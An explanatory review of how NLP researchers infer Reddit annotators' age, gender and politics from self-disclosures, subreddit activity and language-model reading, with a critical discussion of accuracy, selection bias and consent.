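# Inferring annotators' demographics from their online activity: validity and ethics

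## Why researchers infer who their annotators are

Annotators are people who have judged a set of texts. Inferring their demographics means estimating their age, gender, politics or other attributes from records of what they do online, without asking them. These records, called behavioral traces, include posts, communities joined, pages visited and clicks. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field of computer science that deals with human language, use these traces because they often have thousands of judgments but know almost nothing about the people who made them.

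### Annotation and disagreement

Annotation means attaching judgments to texts. For example, a researcher who wants a program to recognize insults shows people a few thousand comments, asks whether each one is insulting, and stores the answers as labels. The researcher then uses the labels to train a model or to evaluate an existing one. An annotator is anyone whose judgment serves as a label, including people who never agreed to annotate.

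Some labels hardly depend on who supplies them. Most readers will agree on whether a sentence mentions Paris, but they will agree much less on whether a joke is offensive, an email is polite or a husband is selfish. NLP researchers call tasks like these last three subjective. They have traditionally handled the disagreement by collecting several labels for each text and keeping the most common one. This approach treats the outvoted labels as mistakes to discard.

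Many researchers no longer treat annotator disagreement as error. Their position, called perspectivism, is that people who disagree on subjective tasks may hold equally legitimate views, and that a dataset should preserve the disagreement. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced the POPQUORN dataset, states that on the more subjective tasks, differences between annotators are valid views and not mistakes. Keeping only the majority label also raises a practical concern. If a fifth of annotators find a comment threatening and the rest do not, a model trained on the majority label learns that the comment is harmless, and its users cannot tell that a fifth of the annotators disagreed.

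Perspectivists differ over how much annotator disagreement to keep. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) describe a weak version of perspectivism, in which researchers gather many labels but eventually merge them into a group opinion, and a strong version, in which they keep every label through training and evaluation.

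Not every disagreement is meaningful. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the text (it may be ambiguous or lack context), to the task (the instructions may be vague) and to the annotators, whose backgrounds, values and mistakes all affect their labels. They distinguish systematic from random variation, of which a model could learn only the first. Sarumi and colleagues list misunderstanding the task and low effort among the causes. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a split vote alone whether the annotators hold different perspectives or some of them were just tired. Knowing who the annotators are helps, because tiredness is a less likely explanation if the split runs along age or gender.

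### How a forum verdict becomes a label

Much of the work on this subject uses r/AmITheAsshole, or AITA, a Reddit community. The photographer Marc Beaulac started it in 2013 to find out whether he had been in the wrong in an argument with female colleagues about their office's temperature. It now has 2.8 million visitors a week.

A user describes a personal conflict and asks whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with a verdict and, usually, a reason. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) explains the codes they use: NTA ("not the asshole") clears the poster, YTA ("you're the asshole") condemns them, and the rarer ESH and NAH mean that everyone or no one, respectively, is at fault. INFO asks for more information. After 18 hours a bot tallies the comments and labels the post with a single verdict. The bot's records for the winter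 of 2022–23, reproduced on the page *amitheasshole flairs*, show NTA on 72% of posts and YTA on 16%.

One of the 135 forum dilemmas used in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) was posted by someone who had not told their partner that they were a millionaire. Suppose a commenter answers YTA and adds that couples should not keep secrets of that size. If a researcher later downloads the thread, the post becomes a text, the YTA becomes its label, and the commenter becomes an annotator without doing anything more. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) uses "annotator" in this sense for the roughly 13,000 commenters in its corpus.

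The bot labels each thread by majority vote, a method perspectivists dislike. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), earlier studies of the forum typically did something similar, reducing each thread to its most upvoted comment or its majority opinion. That paper's own dataset keeps every individual judgment, which lets researchers measure how divided a thread is. Chen and colleagues group YTA with ESH as "at fault" and NTA with NAH as "not at fault," then measure controversy as the share of verdicts on the smaller side. It ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.5, when the thread divides evenly.

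Commenters are unusual annotators because they choose which posts to judge, follow no researcher's instructions, and hear only the poster's side. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, concede that people "participated in" AITA rather than formally annotating it. They still defend the forum as a practical substitute because it is cheap and very large, and because anonymity makes people more willing to talk about themselves. A commenter who types YTA rarely mentions an age or gender. But the same person may have posted a story of their own, and people who tell their own stories on Reddit often include these details. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) relies on this habit to approximate commenters' gender and age from posts they wrote at other times.

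### Self-report, self-disclosure and imputation

Demographic information about annotators can reach a researcher by three routes, and the differences between them bear on both accuracy and ethics.

Self-report, in which researchers ask annotators about themselves, is the simplest way to learn their demographics. For *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge the "canceling" of celebrities, 57 students, activists and researchers labeled YouTube comments and volunteered their gender identity, age, nationality, ethnicity, education and employment status. They knew who wanted this information and could have declined to share it.

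Self-disclosure is a statement someone makes about themselves online for their own purposes. Henderson and colleagues cite a commenter who mentions being 22 while complaining about their mother's plans for Christmas spending. Reddit users also write shorthand such as "I (32F)", meaning a 32-year-old woman, so that strangers can follow their story.

An imputed attribute is one that researchers assign to a person using a rule or a model, without asking them. The model might infer it from the person's vocabulary, the communities they joined, or the hours when they post, and the person may not have disclosed anything.

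Self-disclosure and imputation overlap in practice. Researchers can't read millions of comments by hand, so they use a program to search for phrases like "32F" and record the attributes in a table. Each entry is imputed, even when the person stated the attribute plainly, because the program applies a rule that can misfire. Programs can also go beyond what people said. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* used a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to extract posters' stated gender and found that the model sometimes guessed instead, returning "male" for "my husband."

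Published datasets do not always make clear whether demographics were self-reported or inferred. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022), a review of data for accessibility research, notes that few datasets documented their demographics as self-reported. The review left inferred attributes out of its analysis of reported demographics because inferences can be wrong and can force non-binary people into one of two categories. That seems the right default, because a reader who sees "female: 60%" in a data table needs to know whether the annotators reported their own gender or a program inferred it.

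### What researchers do with the attributes

Researchers can use inferred demographics to weight annotators' judgments. Reddit's users tend to be young, and Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure of 44% aged 18 to 29. A researcher who wants to know what the American public thinks of the secretive millionaire, but has only AITA's verdicts, might give older commenters more weight, which requires knowing who they are. A related idea is the artificial jury. Xu and Jurgens describe Jury Learning, a system that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets its user choose the jurors.

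Another use is to build personas. A profile is a list of attributes, such as "woman, 32, college degree," that a researcher gives to a language model to describe a person or a group. A persona is a fuller description of the same kind. The researcher puts the profile in the prompt and asks the model to judge the millionaire's post as such a person would. This is demographic conditioning, which Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, call sociodemographic prompting. Researchers use it because human annotators cost money and take time, while a model can simulate many of them quickly. Occhipinti and colleagues observe that on subjective tasks, it matters whose judgments the model reproduces, as well as how accurate it is.

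Plepi and colleagues express the goal of simulating a particular annotator as estimating p(v | a, p, T), the probability of a verdict v given the annotator a, the post p, and further information T about that annotator. They use a collection of the annotator's other comments as T. A demographic profile is a much shorter T, and how much it leaves out is an empirical question.

Researchers can also use demographic attributes to audit a model that predicts verdicts. They sort the annotators into groups and check whether the model is as accurate for women as for men, or for older annotators as for younger ones. This check doesn't change the judgments, but it still requires each annotator's group, which on AITA has to be inferred.

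### From a trace to a simulated judgment

These uses depend on a chain of four inferences. For example, suppose the account that answered YTA had once asked for advice in a post that began "I (32F)."

1. Trace to attribute. A program finds "I (32F)" and records a woman aged 32. This fails when the trace misleads or the program misreads it: the story may be fiction, and in any case the writer has since grown older.
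2. Attribute to group tendency. The researcher pools everyone recorded as a woman and finds, let us suppose, that women condemn the millionaire more often than men do. This fails when wrong entries blur the comparison, or when women who state their gender online judge differently from women who do not.
3. Group tendency to this person's judgment. Since women lean toward YTA, the researcher predicts YTA from this woman. This fails whenever she is not typical, and to overlook the possibility is to commit the ecological fallacy, which takes what is true of a group on average to be true of a given member.
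4. Profile to simulated judgment. The researcher puts "a 32-year-old woman" in a prompt and asks a language model for her verdict. This fails when the model ignores the profile, or answers with a stereotype of women in their thirties.

Not every use needs all four inferences. An audit needs little besides the attribute. Weighting also needs a real difference between groups, because giving older annotators more weight changes nothing if old and young judge alike. A persona that represents a whole group doesn't need the inference from group to individual, but it depends heavily on how the model responds to the profile. Only simulating a particular commenter from an inferred profile needs all four, which makes it the most fragile use of this data. Errors in early inferences also carry forward. If the program gets the age wrong, the wrong age goes into the prompt, where nothing marks it as a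 guess.

### Why impute at all, and why not

The best argument for inferring annotators' demographics starts with how rarely papers report them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract descriptions of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at the main NLP conferences and journals. Papers from 2022 to 2025 reported annotators' ages for 7.3% of tasks, their genders for 8.3%, and their political orientation for 0.7% (14 of 1,901 tasks). Papers from 2018 to 2021 reported political orientation for one task.

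These figures cover only what papers report, and a team may collect ages without publishing them. They also cover every kind of task, including many where an annotator's politics could hardly matter. However, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching for words about annotation, and they warn that this probably makes the rates look better than they are. Politics plainly could matter when people rate how good an argument is, but *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews datasets of such ratings and reports that their creators rarely collected political views.

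If a set of labels leans toward the views of young men, researchers cannot show or correct this without some information about who supplied the labels. A researcher who refuses on principle to impute demographics still has the lean in the data but cannot detect it. This argument for imputation is strongest for material like AITA's, where researchers collect judgments long after pseudonymous users made them. It is much weaker for paid annotators, because a researcher who can ask them their age should do that instead.

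The best argument against inferring annotators' demographics is that nobody asked their permission. The woman who wrote "I (32F)" when seeking advice did not offer her age and gender to a study of how women judge other people's finances, and she has probably never heard of it. Researchers in the area recognize the problem. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective tasks to report annotators' age, gender and political orientation, but they add that this should not push anyone to collect sensitive data where it is unnecessary, unsafe or ethically inappropriate, and that annotators' privacy and consent still matter. Plepi and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs could be used to profile people's views of social norms, and they advise against it.

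Better technology will not reconcile these two arguments. Greater accuracy makes the check for bias more trustworthy, which strengthens the case for imputation. But it does not weaken the objection and, if anything, strengthens it, because a correct guess about a stranger's politics exposes more of that person than a wrong one.

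## Extracting age and gender from what people say about themselves

To find stated ages and genders in people's comments, researchers usually use regular expressions, which are search patterns that match any text of a given form. One pattern might match "I am", then any number, then "years old". Because these matches don't depend on what the rest of the sentence means, researchers spend much of their effort preventing and removing false ones.

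### From a phrase to a label

Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, published a Reddit script that later work on AITA adapted. Its age pattern matches "I am" or "I'm", a number, and "years old". It rejects the match if the next letter is an "e", because phrases like "I am 5 years older than my sister" don't give the speaker's age. Its gender patterns match people calling themselves a boy, man, male or guy, or a girl, woman, female or gal. *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025), a catalogue of text features for research on emotion, extends these patterns with "I identify as" and "I was born in" followed by a year.

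People on advice forums tend to give their age and gender in shorthand like "I (32F)". But they label everyone in the story this way, so a post about a couple's argument may contain both "32F" and "35M". Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, therefore accept a tag only if it is close to a first-person singular pronoun. They found such a tag in 15.6% of 250,770 AITA posts.

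A stated age applies only around the time of the post, but researchers can use it to estimate the user's age at other times. Someone who wrote "I (32F)" in 2020 was born in 1987 or 1988, so she was about 30 when she gave a verdict in 2018. *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (Chang, Patel and Razi, 2026), a study of young people's posts across Reddit, similarly counts a user who was 15 in one post as 16 a year later.

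For many users, extraction finds several ages or two genders. Some of these differences come from the passage of time, and others from bad matches or invented stories. Welch and colleagues dropped anyone whose ages differed by more years than the data covered. When a user had stated both genders, they kept the more common one if the other made up less than a fifth of the statements, and otherwise dropped the user. Chang and colleagues removed 145 accounts with impossible histories, such as 15 in 2010 and 19 in 2012. In a further 17,899 cases where a stated age conflicted with the one they had calculated, they kept the calculated age. This makes the data consistent, but nothing in the data shows which age was true.

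Researchers also have to remove bots. Betti and colleagues discarded everything by 3,131 accounts that appeared in r/BotDefense, a community where users report suspicious accounts. Chang and colleagues searched usernames for words like "bot" and "auto", and removed accounts that posted 15 or more times within a minute or whose posts nearly duplicated others. These filters left 14,590 accounts, all of which had stated an age and a gender. The researchers then collected everything those accounts had ever posted and applied the filters again, which removed another 1,798 apparently automated accounts. These were about an eighth of the total but had produced 70% of the posts.

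### An early case: Plepi and colleagues

In 2022, Plepi and colleagues adapted Welch's script to label the age and gender of the 13,000 annotators who gave the 210,000 AITA verdicts in their data. They added patterns for shorthand such as "[32F]" and for phrases with an adjective, such as "I am a quiet man", but excluded "I am a manager". The script labeled 3,392 annotators as women and 2,280 as men, about 42% of the total, and found an age for only about 16%.

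Plepi and colleagues' rules for contradictions resemble Welch's. They accepted a gender only if it made up at least 80% of an annotator's statements about gender. If the stated ages spanned no more than the seven and a half years of data collection, they took the highest. If the range was wider, they suspected fiction, discarded the ages furthest from the median, and required at least three remaining matches. Taking the highest age gives the annotator's age at their latest statement, not when they judged the post. Because the study split annotators into younger and older at 28, someone who gave a verdict at 26 could end up in the older group.

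Plepi and colleagues acknowledge that the script left out non-binary people. This omission is common. Betti and colleagues found 309 AITA posts with other gender tags but excluded them as too few to analyze, and Chang and colleagues considered the ways people express such identities too varied to match reliably. In the resulting data, non-binary annotators are either mislabeled or indistinguishable from people who never mentioned their gender.

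Plepi and colleagues used age and gender only to audit their models afterwards, not to predict verdicts. The models worked from an annotator's other comments, from links between annotators who had judged the same posts, or from an ID alone. The table gives the percentage of verdicts each model predicted correctly on posts it had not seen in training, averaged over annotators.

| What the model used | Men | Women | Gender unknown | Younger | Older | Age unknown |
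|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the annotator's comments | 65.8 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Sample of comments placed before the text | 70.4 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Features learned by guessing who wrote a comment | 68.3 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.2 |
| Links between annotators | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Annotator ID only | 66.0 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 66.0 |

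The largest gap between men and women is 1.2 percentage points, and the largest between younger and older annotators is 1.8. Plepi and colleagues conclude that their models are relatively fair. But a program that always answered NTA would have been right on 71% of these verdicts, more often than any of the models, although the models did beat it on a measure that gives NTA and YTA equal weight. A model that mostly answers NTA will be about equally accurate for any two groups that answer NTA equally often, whatever it has learned about them, so the audit was a weak test of fairness.

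### Adding a language model

Four years later, researchers could have a language model read every post. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) first ran patterns over 456,200 AITA posts. When they checked the results by hand, they found many false matches. The pattern had labeled "I'm 24" as a 24-year-old male, because an "m" followed by a number looks like the tag "M 24". This can mislabel a woman as a man, and no equally common phrase causes the reverse error.

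They then gave each post to Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, with instructions to report only what the post explicitly stated and otherwise answer "unknown". The model sometimes guessed anyway, as in the "my husband" example, and sometimes missed the poster's details when a post involved many people. So Hou and colleagues kept a post only if the pattern and the model extracted the same age and gender, which left 119,063 posts. They converted ages to birth years and dropped users whose gender varied across posts or whose birth years differed by more than a year. This left 105,376 of the 2,441,511 users (4.3%). Of these, 69% were women, and the median birth year was 1998.

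Requiring agreement is sensible because the pattern's errors come from matching characters and the model's come from misreading context, so they should usually not coincide, but they can. Suppose a woman writes, "I'm 24 and my husband won't speak to me." The pattern labels her a 24-year-old man, and the model agrees if it takes "my husband" to mean that the poster is male. Hou and colleagues report hand-checked error rates for other extracted features, such as a post's topic (7 wrong out of 100), but not for these agreed labels, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

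*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy movement damages relationships, also combines the two methods, but it treats the output of strict patterns as the correct answers and checks the language model's extractions against them. This seems less safe, because the patterns supply answers only for easy posts, those with a plain statement like "I am a woman", and a model is most likely to guess when there is no such statement.

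### Do commenters side with their own gender?

Betti and colleagues had asked whether AITA commenters judge men more harshly. Male posters had about twice the odds of a negative verdict, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared men and women who told similar stories. They could not check whether commenters are more lenient toward their own gender, because they did not know the commenters' genders. Hou and colleagues built their user database to test this.

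Hou and colleagues matched commenters with known demographics to posts whose writers had stated theirs, and limited the data to adults. They excluded anyone with more than 100 comments so that a few very active users would not dominate. This left 126,716 verdicts by 18,111 commenters on 36,163 posts. Women wrote 81% of the verdicts. They grouped the verdict codes into two sides, as Chen and colleagues did.

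A raw comparison of same-gender and mixed pairs would mislead. Suppose women cleared 75% of posters and men 70%, regardless of who was asking. Most same-gender pairs in this data are women judging women, so same-gender pairs would clear posters about one point more often than mixed pairs, even though nobody was favoring anyone. Hou and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed-effects logistic regression:

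ln(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂A + β₃C + β₄(A × C) + γX + u + v

π is the probability that a commenter clears the poster. G is 1 if the two share a gender and 0 otherwise. A measures how close they are in age. It is 0 if they are the same age and falls by 1 each time the ratio between their ages grows by a factor of 1.5. C is the logarithm of the commenter's age, and the product A × C lets the effect of closeness in age differ between younger and older commenters. X holds the controls, which include each person's gender, the poster's age, and the post's topic, length and score. The last two terms make the model "mixed". The term u gives every post its own baseline, since some posters behaved worse than others, and v does the same for every commenter, since some people are more lenient.

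Commenters who shared the poster's gender were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear the poster (95% confidence interval 2.54 to 3.81). This effect is modest, given that about 70% of all verdicts cleared the poster. Age mattered less. Each narrowing of the ratio between their ages by a factor of 1.5 added 1.03 points, and the effect was no longer statistically significant among commenters aged 38.

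The gender effect also depended on the gender of the other person in the conflict. Among posts that stated that person's age and gender, the effect was 5.43 points when the two people were of different genders and indistinguishable from zero when they were of the same gender. This suggests that commenters take sides in conflicts between a man and a woman rather than favoring their own gender in general. However, the study is observational, and a commenter's gender may be a proxy for experiences that the model does not include.

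The 3.18-point difference is between commenters who share the poster's gender and those who don't, not between men and women, so a researcher who knows only the commenter's gender cannot use it to predict a verdict.

### False matches, false statements and old ones

Hand checks suggest that well-built patterns rarely misread a text. Welch and colleagues checked 100 users and found that their script had assigned the right gender 94% of the time and the right age 96% of the time. *AskDoc* (2025), a study of medical questions on Reddit, reports 97.6% for gender and 99.7% for age, although its patterns missed people who wrote "I am twenty-five" or "I am in my mid-20s". Henderson and colleagues, whose broader patterns include non-binary terms, judged that 9 of 100 demographic matches were not clean disclosures.

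These checks compare a label with the text it came from. Welch and colleagues showed their checkers only the posts that had matched the script's rules, and they concede that nobody can know the users' true attributes. If a 16-year-old writes "I am 19 years old" and the script records 19, the label passes the check.

Researchers guard against untrue statements mainly by looking for contradictions, which requires at least two statements from the same person. Hou and colleagues drew 105,376 users from at most 119,063 posts, so at least 87% of the users must have had exactly one post with a usable disclosure. The consistency rule could not check these users, so a man who posted a single invented story as a woman would pass every filter.

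Outdated statements are a smaller problem. Researchers can calculate a person's current age from their birth year. Gender can also change, but researchers usually assume that it hasn't. Chang and colleagues found a change for only 5 of 12,792 authors, which supports the assumption, but their patterns recognized only two genders and so could not detect anyone who had come to identify as non-binary.

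### People who never disclose

Even if every label were correct, labeled people might judge differently from everyone else. Welch and colleagues point out that people who don't want to be identified are less likely to write the sentences that the patterns match. Disclosure also varies by topic. Betti and colleagues found age and gender tags in 19% of AITA posts about family, 12% of those about work and money, and 10% of those in a category that covers driving and games. They describe disclosure as even across topics, but this seems overstated because the highest of these rates is nearly twice the lowest.

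It is hard to tell whether women are overrepresented among Hou and colleagues' users, because nobody has a reliable count of AITA's members. The nearest thing is a survey from August 2019, which more than 15,000 people completed. Vice's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides* reports that 63% identified as female. But these respondents also selected themselves, and Vice notes that women are often more likely to finish surveys. Just over half had never posted or commented, so the survey mostly describes AITA's readers rather than its annotators.

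Hou and colleagues tested for selection by comparing the activity of users with and without known demographics. Among people who had both posted and commented, the 40,030 with known demographics had written an average of 2.12 posts and 28.85 comments, against 1.57 and 26.33 for the other 177,721. Their comments were also somewhat longer, at 350 characters against 313. They conclude that the two groups do not differ strongly.

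This comparison is reassuring about activity, but it leaves out most of the annotators. Hou and colleagues took demographics from posts, so their database excludes the 1,720,007 people who only comment, 89% of everyone who comments on AITA. The remaining 11% have all posted about a conflict of their own at least once, and may well be more sympathetic to others who do the same.

Activity is also the wrong thing to compare, because two people can write the same number of comments, of the same length, and disagree about every post. The effect that Hou and colleagues measured could easily depend on disclosure, because someone who thinks their gender matters to a quarrel may be more likely both to mention it and to side with their own gender when judging. If so, 3.18 points overstates the effect among commenters in general.

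A more direct test would use the verdicts, which are public even when the commenter has disclosed nothing. Researchers could check whether people with and without known demographics, including those who only comment, judge the same posters not at fault equally often. A large difference would be evidence against generalizing from the labeled users. A small difference would give some support for generalizing, but it could not show that women who state their gender judge as other women do, because nobody knows which of the remaining commenters are women.

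## Predicting attributes that people have not disclosed

Searching for stated ages and genders misses most people. Hou and colleagues obtained demographics for only 4.3% of AITA's users, and for none of the 1.7 million who comment there without ever posting. Many of the people missed have probably commented elsewhere on Reddit, and what they wrote, or just where they wrote it, may reveal attributes they never stated. Researchers use this activity to build predictors, which are rules or models that estimate a person's attribute, usually with a score attached.

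### Participation in communities

Reddit consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, including AITA. People of different ages, genders and politics tend to choose different subreddits, so where someone comments is some evidence of these attributes.

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, measured how subreddits lean by age, gender and US party. They used 5.1 billion comments but ignored what the comments said. Their method has four steps:

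1. They train a community embedding, which gives each of the 10,006 largest subreddits a position in a 150-dimensional space. Two subreddits end up close together if many of the same people comment in both.
2. They choose a "seed pair" of subreddits that differ mainly in one attribute, such as r/AskMen and r/AskWomen for gender. Subtracting one position from the other gives a direction in the space.
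3. They find nine more pairs of similar subreddits separated by nearly the same direction, and average all ten directions. For party, the seed pair is r/democrats and r/Conservative, and one added pair is r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters.
4. They project every subreddit onto the averaged direction. A subreddit's score depends on whether its membership is more like that of the subreddits at one end or at the other.

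The scores match outside data fairly well. For subreddits about occupations, such as r/pharmacy and r/Carpentry, the gender score correlated at 0.89 with the occupations' gender balance in a national survey. For subreddits about cities, the party score correlated at only 0.39 with the 2016 presidential vote. But both checks tested the scores of communities, and Waller and Anderson warn that the scores are "measures of social associations, not individual characteristics."

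Other researchers have applied the scores to individuals anyway. They usually average the scores of the subreddits where a person comments, weighted by the number of comments in each. Someone with nine comments in r/Carpentry and one in r/pharmacy gets a score close to r/Carpentry's. This risks the ecological fallacy, because we cannot tell from r/Carpentry's masculine lean which of its members are women.

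Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, tested how well such predictions work. They used the same kind of search patterns as the AITA studies, with additions such as "I'm a democrat", and collected more than 850,000 self-declarations from 2016 to 2020. These covered about 400,000 users each for gender and birth year, but only 6,118 for party. They split each attribute into two groups: male or female, born before or after the median year, and Democrat or Republican.

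They compared the embedding with Naive Bayes, a much older and simpler method. Naive Bayes starts from labeled users and calculates what share of each group's comments goes to each subreddit. For a new user, it adds up the evidence from every comment:

ln(P(woman) / P(man)) = ln(w / m) + Σ xⱼ × ln(p(j | woman) / p(j | man))

The left side is the log-odds that the user is a woman. On the right, w and m are the shares of women and men among the labeled users, xⱼ is the number of comments the new user wrote in subreddit j, and p(j | woman) is the share of women's comments that went to subreddit j.

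Suppose r/SkincareAddiction receives 0.4% of women's comments and 0.1% of men's, while r/buildapc, where people discuss assembling computers, receives 0.2% of women's and 0.6% of men's. Each comment in r/SkincareAddiction then adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the log-odds that the user is a woman, and each comment in r/buildapc subtracts ln 3, or 1.099. If the labeled users include as many women as men, the log-odds start at zero. A user with two comments in r/SkincareAddiction and one in r/buildapc has log-odds of 1.67, or odds of about 5.3 to 1, which is an 84% probability of being a woman.

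The method is "naive" because it treats every comment as independent evidence. Ten comments in r/SkincareAddiction would give odds of more than a million to one, even if the user wrote them all in one afternoon while shopping for a present. The method's advantage is that anyone can inspect its weights. In the data of Cinus and colleagues, both of these subreddits were among the most influential for predicting gender, along with r/raisedbynarcissists. The most influential for birth year included r/teenagers and r/Minecraft.

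Cinus and colleagues compared predictors by their AUC ("area under the curve"). For predicting whether someone is a woman, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The table also shows the difference, in percentage points, between each method's estimate of a group's share in a set of users and the true share.

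| Attribute | AUC, Naive Bayes | AUC, embedding | Error in group share, Naive Bayes | Error in group share, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.80 | 0.67 | 11 | 33 |
| Birth year | 0.74 | 0.63 | 14 | 19 |
| Party | 0.71 | 0.67 | 18 | 21 |

Naive Bayes performed best on every attribute, although it needed about 1,000 labeled users to overtake the embedding, which needs none. An AUC of 0.80 means that, given one user who has an attribute and one who doesn't, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five. That is a lot of errors if the predictions are used to tell a language model that a particular commenter is a woman.

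### Calibration and group shares

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor with a respectable AUC can still give inaccurate labels. When Cinus and colleagues counted the labels that the embedding produced, their estimates of the gender share were off by an average of 48 percentage points. Their users were split almost evenly, so the method must have put nearly everyone in the same group. The scores contained some information about gender, but the cutoff between "man" and "woman" was in the wrong place.

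A predictor is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities. For example, among users it gives a 70% chance of being a woman, about 70% are women. Naive Bayes tends to be overconfident, for the reason given in the skincare example. Cinus and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores, without changing their order, to match the proportions observed among labeled users.

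Calibrated scores let a researcher estimate a group's size without deciding who belongs to it. If ten users each have a 70% chance of being a woman, the researcher can expect about seven women among them. This method, called quantification, can work even when individual labels are poor, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A researcher who knows the error rates can also correct for the mistakes that don't cancel.

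For example, suppose a predictor labels 75% of women as women but also labels 30% of men as women. In a set of 800 women and 200 men, it produces 600 correct "woman" labels and 60 false ones. It has mislabeled 260 people, and the raw count suggests that the set is 66% women. The researcher can recover the true share with

p = (c − f) / (t − f)

where c is the share of the set with the label "woman", t is the share of women who get that label, and f is the share of men who get it. Here p = (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.75 − 0.30) = 0.80, which is exactly right. Cinus and colleagues used a version of this correction for the errors in the table.

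Those errors are less impressive than they look, however, because each set of users in the test had roughly the same split between groups as the whole dataset. Always guessing "51% male", without looking at the subreddits, would have been off only by chance variation, which averages about 4 points for a set of 100 users. Cinus and colleagues did not include this baseline, and Naive Bayes missed by 11 points. The share of women among AITA's commenters needs estimating because it may be very different from Reddit's, so a better test would use sets with very different splits.

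Quantification also can't always replace individual labels. A group share is enough to describe who comments on a forum, but a researcher can't use it to choose the profile for a model that simulates one particular commenter.

### Text read by a language model

Cinus and colleagues left out the text of comments because processing so much of it was impractical. But extracting some information about a writer from text doesn't require a large model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using Reddit comments often beat a naive guess about attributes such as gender and country of origin, though the results varied by subreddit.

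*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to profiling by language models by showing that general-purpose models could infer attributes without any training on labeled users. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual maneuver.

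Staab and colleagues read 520 Reddit profiles and labelled each with whatever they could work out about eight attributes. They then gave the comments to GPT-4 without the names of the subreddits. The model's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. The first guess matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income.

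These percentages cover only the attributes that human readers could work out. The readers were reasonably certain of the person's sex for 279 of the 520 profiles, and of age for 120. The 97.8% accuracy for sex therefore leaves out almost half of the profiles, probably the hardest ones. Some labels also needed little inference. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, ages and similar details from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on the easiest labels fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. Its accuracy on the hardest labels fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, which suggests that the model was using subtler clues for those.

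Later studies that compared models' guesses with what people reported about themselves found more modest results. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) includes a side experiment in which three models were asked to infer an author's attributes from one post at a time. The 10,000 posts came from X, and their 1,000 authors had answered a survey. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about gender 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "female". It was right about race 79% of the time, but always answering "White" would have done just as well. The model recognized 96% of White authors and only 17% of Black authors. It did slightly better than such a fixed answer on political ideology (35% against 31%) and no better on the remaining six attributes, which included age, income and education. The other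 two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to answer for most posts.

A single post is a hard test because these posts averaged only 92 characters. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, show how much it helps to have more text. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 Reddit users, combined each user's comments within each subreddit, and asked GPT-4o whether the writer was a Democrat or a Republican, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a party's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that party that are right. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

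On non-political subreddits, GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it judged one subreddit's comments at a time. When Lee and colleagues took a majority vote of the model's most confident answers for each user, the score rose to 0.80. In general, the least confident answers were close to random, and the most confident scored above 0.8. A researcher could therefore keep only the confident labels, but the sample would then include only people who write like typical members of their party.

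Relying on a model's stated confidence without checking it would be unwise. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts by people whose ages did not fit the stereotype, and reports wrong ages and badly calibrated confidence. Three texts can't show how often this happens, but demographic predictors are most likely to be wrong about people who don't fit the stereotype.

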